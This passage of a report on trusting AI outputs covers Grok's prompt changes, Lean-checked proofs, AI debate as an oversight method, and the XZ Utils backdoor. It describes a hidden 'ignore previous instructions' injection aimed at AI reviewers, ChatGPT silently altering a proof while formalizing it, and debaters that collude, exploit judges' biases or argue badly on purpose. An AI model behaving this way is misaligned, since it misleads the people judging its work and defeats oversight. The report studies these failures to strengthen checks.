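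Barnes thought timing was crucial. If people adopt assistants that track the truth before powerful persuasive systems arrive, those assistants can filter out manipulation. Once persuasive systems are common, whoever controls them could co-opt any scheme for certifying truthful AI.

### Grok under new instructions

A trusted assistant can change overnight without changing its name, as xAI's Grok did in 2025. Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X, receives standing instructions from its developer, called a system prompt, along with every question. According to the company statement that VentureBeat quoted, someone made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies.

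xAI said that the change broke its internal policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it had got around the company's review process, and that xAI had blamed an unapproved change once before, in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. The company promised extra checks, a team to watch for incidents around the clock, and publication of its prompts on the software site GitHub so that anyone could comment on each alteration.

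In July Grok began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought back outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones. The apology, reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), added that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

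According to xAI's explanation, then, the model was the same on 8 July as on 6 July. The name and the account were also the same, and a signature on each reply would still have verified. But the system had changed, so a record compiled up to 6 July would no longer have described it accurately.

New errors also take time to show up in a long record. Suppose a tracker has scored 10,000 of an assistant's claims and found 95% of them correct. If the next 100 are all false, the overall score falls only to about 94%. If the tracker counted just the latest 100 claims, the score would fall to zero. But a score from so few claims has a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 0.4 for the long record, so it would miss a small decline. These figures assume that the false claims are obvious. Grok's were, and users noticed within hours. People can also exploit the slow response of a long record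 by building up a good one first, as a contributor to the XZ Utils software did, or by taking over an institution that already has one, as a group of editors did at Croatian Wikipedia.

Publishing the instructions should help, since outsiders could then test the assistant again whenever the instructions change. xAI blamed the July posts on a prompt that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison reported that this text was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. He urged xAI to update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys new instructions, because its manual process was clearly inadequate. xAI could also attach a signed hash of the current instructions to every reply, so that readers would know at once when the instructions had changed. Readers would still have to trust xAI to sign the instructions Grok was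 really using.

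## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

When a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, readers can check it without trusting her. A short computer program tests every step, and the result is the same whether the proof came from a famous professor, a crank or an AI system trained to persuade. The aim, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture".

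Mathematicians wanted machine checking because human referees cannot fully verify some proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that no arrangement packs spheres more tightly than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were "99%" sure of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales launched a project to check the proof by machine and finished it in 2014.

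### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. A proof goes through four steps:

1. The author writes the statement in Lean's language, using definitions from Mathlib or her own.
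2. She supplies a proof, which can be of any length and can come from any person or machine.
3. A large program translates the statement and proof into a minimal logical language.
4. A small program called the kernel checks each step of the translation against fixed rules. One invalid step is enough for it to reject the proof.

Here is a complete example:

```
theorem factors : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
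  ⟨83, 97, by decide, by decide, by decide⟩
```

The first line states that 8051 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The second gives 83 and 97 and has Lean confirm by calculation that both exceed 1 and that their product is 8051. This check takes two comparisons and one multiplication. Finding the factors by trying the prime numbers in order would take 23 divisions to reach 83.

The gap between the work of finding a proof and the work of checking it grows quickly with the proof's length. If a proof has *n* steps and the author could try *k* moves at each, there are *k*ⁿ possible sequences, but the kernel checks only the *n* steps of the submitted proof. With 10 moves and 20 steps, that is 10²⁰ sequences against 20 checks. Good mathematicians and AI systems search much more efficiently than by blind trial, but finding a proof still takes more work than checking it.

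The largest example so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17.4 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The work took almost six weeks, while one checking program accepted the result in about 28 minutes and another in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

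A person or an AI still has to write the formal version of a proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and another 17 to formalize and verify it. The time this takes is falling fast. Anthropic's systems needed 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and, by the company's account, 30 hours in November.

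Machine-checked proofs cost less to check than to write, whereas ordinary prose, by Forethought's figures, costs far more to check. A persuader also gains nothing by trying many variants of a false proof, because a proof-checking kernel without bugs rejects them all.

An AI model reading the same proof in English would give much weaker protection. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes a biomechanics paper with text hidden in one of its figures, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The text told AI reviewers to ignore their previous instructions and review the paper favourably. Such text would not sway a kernel, which only checks whether each step of a formal proof follows the rules.

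### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. They found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

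Even these results needed further checks. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Is the formal statement the right one? Does Lean process the code without errors? Does the code prove exactly the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? By 12 November, nobody had systematically run these tests on the OpenAI results.

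Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't formally state the paper's main theorem (quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code formalized every main theorem, but a reader who saw the code it published alongside the papers could easily assume so.

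Experts have to read line by line any result that has no Lean proof. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

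In one of the most striking results, the model proved that the zeta function and the Dirichlet *L*-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for rigging. Alpöge's later proof implies the same conclusion, because it shows that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. That strongly supports the October result, though not the argument the model gave for it.

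Other results are still in doubt. In late November, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical difficulties in his own work. But nobody had verified the proof, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *Математики обеспокоились способностью ИИ решать сложные задачи* (2026). Another paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The paper relied on two others from the same release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

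### When the words and the code differ

A formal proof can be correct while the written proof beside it is wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A faulty proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and treats both factors as non-negative. The factorization is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored version equals −1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

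Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to ChatGPT and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The claim is true, but anyone told that Lean had checked the written argument would believe something false.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in OpenAI's paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code has a different bound and reaches it by a substantially different argument. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

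The mismatch between the paper's written proof and the Lean proof matters a great deal to readers who want to learn why the theorem is true or to use a step from the paper elsewhere, because the Lean proof makes the written one seem reliable even though nobody has checked it. It hardly matters to readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true.

Better software can't remove the problem entirely. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. Faithful translation of a particular text is still possible, but someone has to compare the formal version with the original. *Unit* (2026), which presents another proof checker, suggests making this easier by showing readers which constructions and lemmas the formal proof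 uses, so they can check them against a detailed written proof.

### Definitions, bugs and importance

A formal statement can look right but depend on a wrong definition. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have tried for centuries to determine whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose an author's definition accidentally includes the number itself among its divisors. The divisors of every number above 1 would then add up to more than the number, so Lean would accept a very short proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect. Each step would be valid, but the proof wouldn't settle the original question.

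Alpöge avoided this risk by proving a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software, report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that two independent tools confirmed that the proved statement matches Mathlib's. Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably have exposed a faulty definition.

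The kernel may have a bug. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner describes a short spike in bug discoveries, but he had not seen an AI exploit a bug unless someone had asked it to. The usual remedy is to run several checkers written by different people. If three checkers each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their failures were independent, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a million. But a flaw in the logic they share could make all three accept a false proof. Breitner therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

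A machine check does not establish whether a theorem is new or important. The mathematician Ana Caraiani, also at Imperial, told the Financial Times that mathematics was never only about proving results, and that its role is to build and understand structures. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports. A reader can therefore know the hypothesis is true without knowing anyone who can explain why.

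### What a reader still takes on trust

Few people can read 17 million lines of code or judge whether a definition of the zeta function is correct. A layperson who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of Alpöge's proof still relies on other people, though hardly at all on Alpöge.

| Question | How people answered it for the Riemann proof | Whom the layperson trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts had vetted Mathlib's version | Mathlib's reviewers |
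| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared them | The toolmakers and the people who ran the tools |
| Is every step valid? | Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted it | Enough of those people to include one honest, competent checker |
| Why is it true, and what follows? | Number theorists are still working on this | Number theorists |

Capturing one person would achieve little here, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the second and third checks. A captor would have a better chance of passing off a false proof by changing a definition in Mathlib before most people relied on it. Readers can guard against that by asking several mathematicians who don't work together to read the few lines that matter.

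Institutions are slower to accept proofs. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026).

Reputation matters much more when there is no public formal proof. In October OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can judge the claim only by how much they trust OpenAI and the committee.

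Reputation also affects what gets read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that some of the 722 manuscripts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. He looked at them because they came from OpenAI. An unknown mathematician with a correct formal proof of a well-known statement needs a famous name less, because a sceptical reader can run the checker before deciding whether the author deserves attention.

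### Valid steps from disputed premises

Only part of what a long reflection would discuss could be put into machine-checked proofs. Participants could formalize theorems about voting rules, or prove that some set of moral principles is inconsistent. They could also use Lean, which was designed partly for checking software, to prove that the program counting their votes follows the rule they agreed on.

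Some moral arguments have steps that Lean can check. The philosopher Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox compares three possible worlds. In world A, a million people have excellent lives. World A+ has the same people, plus another million whose lives are worth living but much less good. World B also has two million people, all equally well off, at a level below A's but above the average in A+. The argument has three premises:

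1. Adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a world worse, so A+ is at least as good as A.
2. B has more wellbeing than A+ and shares it equally, so B is at least as good as A+.
3. If one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

It follows that B is at least as good as A, although everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A. Lean can verify this in one line by applying the third premise to the other two. Anyone who rejects the conclusion then has to reject a premise, and can't dismiss the argument as a trick of reasoning. But Lean can't determine which premise they should reject, or whether they and the person who wrote the argument mean the same thing by "worth living".

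The check helps more if she doubts the reasoning than if she doubts the premises. Suppose a longer argument has three premises, each of which she believes with 90% probability, and she is 80% sure that the reasoning is valid. If these are independent, the chance that the argument is sound is 0.9³ × 0.8, or about 58%. A formal proof that the reasoning is valid raises this to about 73%, and only better grounds for the premises can raise it further.

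Persuaders would therefore concentrate on the premises. An AI could search thousands of combinations for a set that sounds reasonable and implies the conclusion its owner wants, and the kernel would correctly accept every valid proof. A rival could do the same for the opposite conclusion. Participants who saw both proofs would learn that the two sets of premises can't all be true, but they would still have to decide which premises to give up. They would need evidence, and often testimony, to judge empirical premises, and there is no agreed set of answers for checking moral ones. Many arguments would also have steps that nobody could formalize, and finding the weak step in such an argument would take other help, such as a second AI system to look for it.

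## Two AI systems arguing before a weaker judge

A participant who can't find the weak step in an argument could ask a second AI system to look for it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a method for training AI on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. It works as follows:

1. Two systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
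2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Alaska's summers or Bali's beaches, because the debate follows only one line of the possible arguments. If both systems are strong, the judge can assume that each chose its best line. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate moves in the board game Go can watch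 two professionals play and see from the score who is probably better.

### Finding one bad step in a thousand

Suppose an AI system presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is flawed. The judge can check any single step but has no time to check them all. The system first states what it has established by step 500, and a critic says which half contains the flaw. The system then states what it has established by the middle of that half, the critic chooses again, and so on.

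| Exchange | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps still in dispute | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

After ten exchanges, the judge checks one step. The number of exchanges is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, rounded up, so an argument with a million steps needs 20 exchanges. If the argument has no flaw, the critic must point at a sound step and loses.

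The judge doesn't need to know either system's record, but the critic has to choose the half of the argument that contains the flaw at every exchange. If it does so with 95% probability each time, it reaches the flawed step after ten exchanges about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A critic that guesses reaches it about one time in a thousand.

Irving and colleagues also proved, more generally, that ideal debaters would let a judge who can only do quick checks settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a short proof. They call this an analogy, because the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an algorithm.

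### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is false, training by debate rewards the better liar. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption is true in a particular setting.

The earlier example of a judge who accepts 1% of unsound arguments shows how a critic could help. A persuader that tests 300 independent drafts has about a 95% chance of finding one that she accepts. Suppose a critic exposes the flaw in 90% of the drafts that would otherwise get past her. If the persuader can't predict what the critic will notice, its chance of success falls to 9.5%. If it can model the critic as well as the judge, 0.1% of its drafts get past both, and it needs about 3,000 drafts instead of 300 for the same 95% chance.

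A human judge can't keep up with a persuader that uses more and more computing time, but a critic running on the same technology might. This is the main reason to expect debate to hold up better than unaided reading as persuaders improve.

The judge's own beliefs may still bias the verdict. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may need premises that both systems accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, or finding people less prone to this bias. They also admit that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral views.

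### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also make it impossible for the critic to know which half to choose. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a project that tested debate with human debaters and judges. According to BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and the team had no fix at the time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

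For example, suppose a dishonest debater says that 8051 is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a divisor no larger than its square root, here about 89.7. So she claims that 8051 has no divisors from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. The critic knows that 83 is a divisor and chooses the upper range. After a few more exchanges, the judge divides 8051 by 83, gets 97, and rules against her.

Now suppose the number is the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater again splits the possible divisors into ranges and says that none contains a divisor. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but it and the judge can only guess which. The judge can't simply side with a critic who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could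 say that about any sound argument. Here the critic could show her the quick test, but many subjects have no test like it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. In their version, a prover splits its claim into a few subclaims. The critic, now called the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining claim. In each round, the prover's reward is:

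reward = stake × direction × (outcome − estimator's earlier probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover says the probability is too low and −1 if it says the probability is too high. Before the last round, the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims determine the outcome. An estimator that contradicts its earlier estimate therefore loses points if the prover correctly said which way the estimate was wrong.

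A dishonest prover can't benefit from a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose it offers ten subclaims, and both sides know that one is false but not which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true while ruling out that all ten are. The prover has to find a subclaim where the estimator is badly wrong, but a subclaim picked at random is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point.

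Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things. An honest prover can earn a guaranteed minimum against any estimator. And for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power who keeps its average reward below a limit that falls as it gives fewer correct answers. The guarantee for the honest prover has two conditions. It must be able to answer every subclaim it raises, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't do much damage to the conclusion:

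chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

An argument is more stable when ρ is smaller. In one example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to remove that majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step could make the proof certain to fail.

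The guarantee therefore does little for the 1,000-step argument. Halving gives a ρ of 2 in each of ten rounds, and the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. That is 2^10, or 1,024, so the method takes no less work than checking every step. It suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs instead.

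If a true conclusion has only an unstable argument, the honest prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such arguments from false ones, but in a long reflection it would favour the views people already hold. The guarantee also covers only average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the six authors found and fixed.

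### Debaters who know more than the judge

Experiments have used judges that lack information the debaters have, and judges that see everything the debaters see but are less able to work out the answer.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested a simple case in which the judge had less information than the debaters. The judge was an image-recognition program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater who could see the whole image took turns choosing them. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name a false digit at the start. When it could change its answer later, accuracy was 74.4%.

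Later experiments used questions about long texts that the judge couldn't read. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Longer debates in which debaters could quote the hidden text helped more. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker models judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

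These gains shrink when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that debate helps partly by showing the judge evidence. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate helped less there and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. Their score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge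 worked through the problem itself in the correct verdicts they reviewed.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
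| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

The Qwen pair in the first row gained only 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tested what the critic said. In the last two rows, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges began to summarise the critics' speeches instead of checking the code. In this report's terms, these judges switched from a content-based defence to a source-based one.

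Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. So these experiments support asking an independent critic for one objection, but they provide little evidence about long exchanges like the halving procedure. Five pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule.

Weak judges may do better if the two systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the systems worked through their disagreements step by step until they reached a consensus that the judge could verify. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two systems, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

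### Contested claims and judges with mistaken beliefs

People in a long reflection would come to most debates with opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and answered the judge's questions. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The AI systems had scientific sources to cite, so they also knew more than the judges.

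Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with one adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a single adviser argued against a judge's initial answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of one-adviser sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved by 7 points with debate and 5 with one adviser, and the difference in their final accuracy between the two formats could be due to chance.

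Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used no hidden sources. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the 507 participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three turns of up to 100 words each.

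| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Heard one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Judged a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Judged a debate, then discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Judged debates, group majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Judged debates, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The discussion added nothing, since its participants had already reached 63.0% before they talked. Voting did best, which supports Irving and colleagues' suggestion. The gain for people judging alone is a little hard to interpret, because they happened to start ten points below those who heard one adviser. Their final accuracy is also low. If such a judge is equally reliable on true and false claims, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and should raise an outsider's confidence from 20% to only about 25%.

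Other biases may do more damage. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether human judges favour a debater who exploits any of four weaknesses: anchoring on an early number, deference to jargon, failure to notice fallacies, and a preference for longer answers. A system trained to win would have an incentive to exploit all four.

Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate in Carro and colleagues' study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When seven copies of Claude discussed a debate, those in a correct minority gave in to the majority 16.5% of the time, while those in a mistaken minority corrected themselves 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, correct minorities gave in 11.1%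 of the time and mistaken ones corrected themselves 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

Some evidence suggests that truth helps a debater. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI systems are more persuasive to AI judges when they argue for positions they already believe. Training may weaken that advantage. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and others in which debate training made a model better at mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 study, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training made a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward than the usual training by an AI judge did.

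### Trusting neither speaker

Debate lets a reader learn something from two speakers she doesn't trust, even if neither has a track record. The speakers must have opposing aims and roughly equal ability, since, as Irving and colleagues warn, a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other can't refute. They must also be able to show her evidence that neither could have faked. For example, a debate won't help her learn whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows her the coin. If the dispute comes down to a private observation, or a moral premise that one side finds obvious, she has to rely on the speakers' word or her own intuition.

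Capture undermines the assumption that the two systems have opposing aims. A captured debater who argues hard for a falsehood does little harm, because debate is designed for one side to do that. The danger is that a captured system assigned to expose the falsehood will argue badly on purpose.

Suppose an honest critic exposes 90% of false arguments and wrongly talks the judge out of 10% of true ones, while a captured critic lets everything through. If the critic has a 10% chance of being captured, an argument that survives should move the judge from 20% to 55%, rather than the 69% she would reach if the critic were certain to be honest. The arithmetic is the same as for the trusted speaker in the first example of capture. The judge no longer has to trust the speaker making the case, but she depends just as much on the critic.

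None of the experiments by Elasky, Rahman or Carro and their colleagues included a debater that was trying to lose. The nearest evidence comes from critics that were no better than the judge. They did not lower the judges' scores, but the judges checked far less when a critic was present. A judge who hears a deliberately weak objection may similarly conclude that someone has already done the checking. If only one side really argues, she is in nearly the same position as Rahman and colleagues' participants who had a single adviser. Half of them gave up a right answer when the adviser opposed it. If the systems cooperate, a captured one can help a falsehood even more easily, by agreeing with it.

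Irving and colleagues worry that two systems trained against each other might both become honest and forget how to spot lies because they no longer meet any, so that whichever one started lying again first would win. They also note that rewarding both systems for seeming honest would let them collude.

Several critics, like several trusted sources, help only if no single party can control them all, so copies of one model add no protection. But the simplest way to make the debaters equally strong is to use the same model on both sides, as Rahman, Carro and their colleagues did. Anyone who secretly altered that model would control both debaters.

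A judge can also run the debate twice and have the systems swap sides. Irving and colleagues suggested this to cancel any advantage from speaking first, and it could also expose a captured debater. Suppose one system secretly wants a falsehood to win. It loses on purpose when it argues for the truth, but an honest opponent has a chance to refute it when it argues for the falsehood. If the falsehood wins one debate and loses the other, the judge knows that something is wrong, though not which system to blame. A captor who controlled both systems could make the falsehood win both times.

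## The trusted contributor behind the XZ Utils backdoor

An attacker who can't take over a trusted source may be able to become one. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan did this in the XZ Utils software project, and the project's public records show how.

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files. It is open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes, while a maintainer decides which ones to accept. Lasse Collin, who had helped design its file format, maintained it largely alone as an unpaid hobby. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system, used XZ Utils. On several versions of Linux, the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely also loaded part of XZ Utils. Whoever controlled XZ Utils could therefore try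 to create a secret way into many servers.

### Two years of useful work

The programmer Russ Cox compiled *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) from public messages and code records. It starts with a trivial patch, or proposed change, that Tan sent on 29 October 2021. The patches that followed fixed small problems and seem harmless even in retrospect. Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

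Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found that most of Tan's work on XZ Utils was on documentation and translations. Tan also reviewed other people's code competently and answered users' questions. Such work attracts little scrutiny, and it relieved Collin of many tasks.

In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow. Dennis Ens joined in soon afterwards. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Tan might take a bigger role. Ens said he was sorry but that "the community desires more". On 29 June, Collin wrote that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

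The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses behind this pressure had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to get Collin to hand over control, although Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts. If he is right, one attacker was posing to Collin as several people who shared an opinion.

By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as a co-maintainer, did not need anyone's approval to add code. By March 2023, Tan was publishing the releases and had arranged for Google's automatic testing service to send Tan its bug reports. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to a service they controlled.

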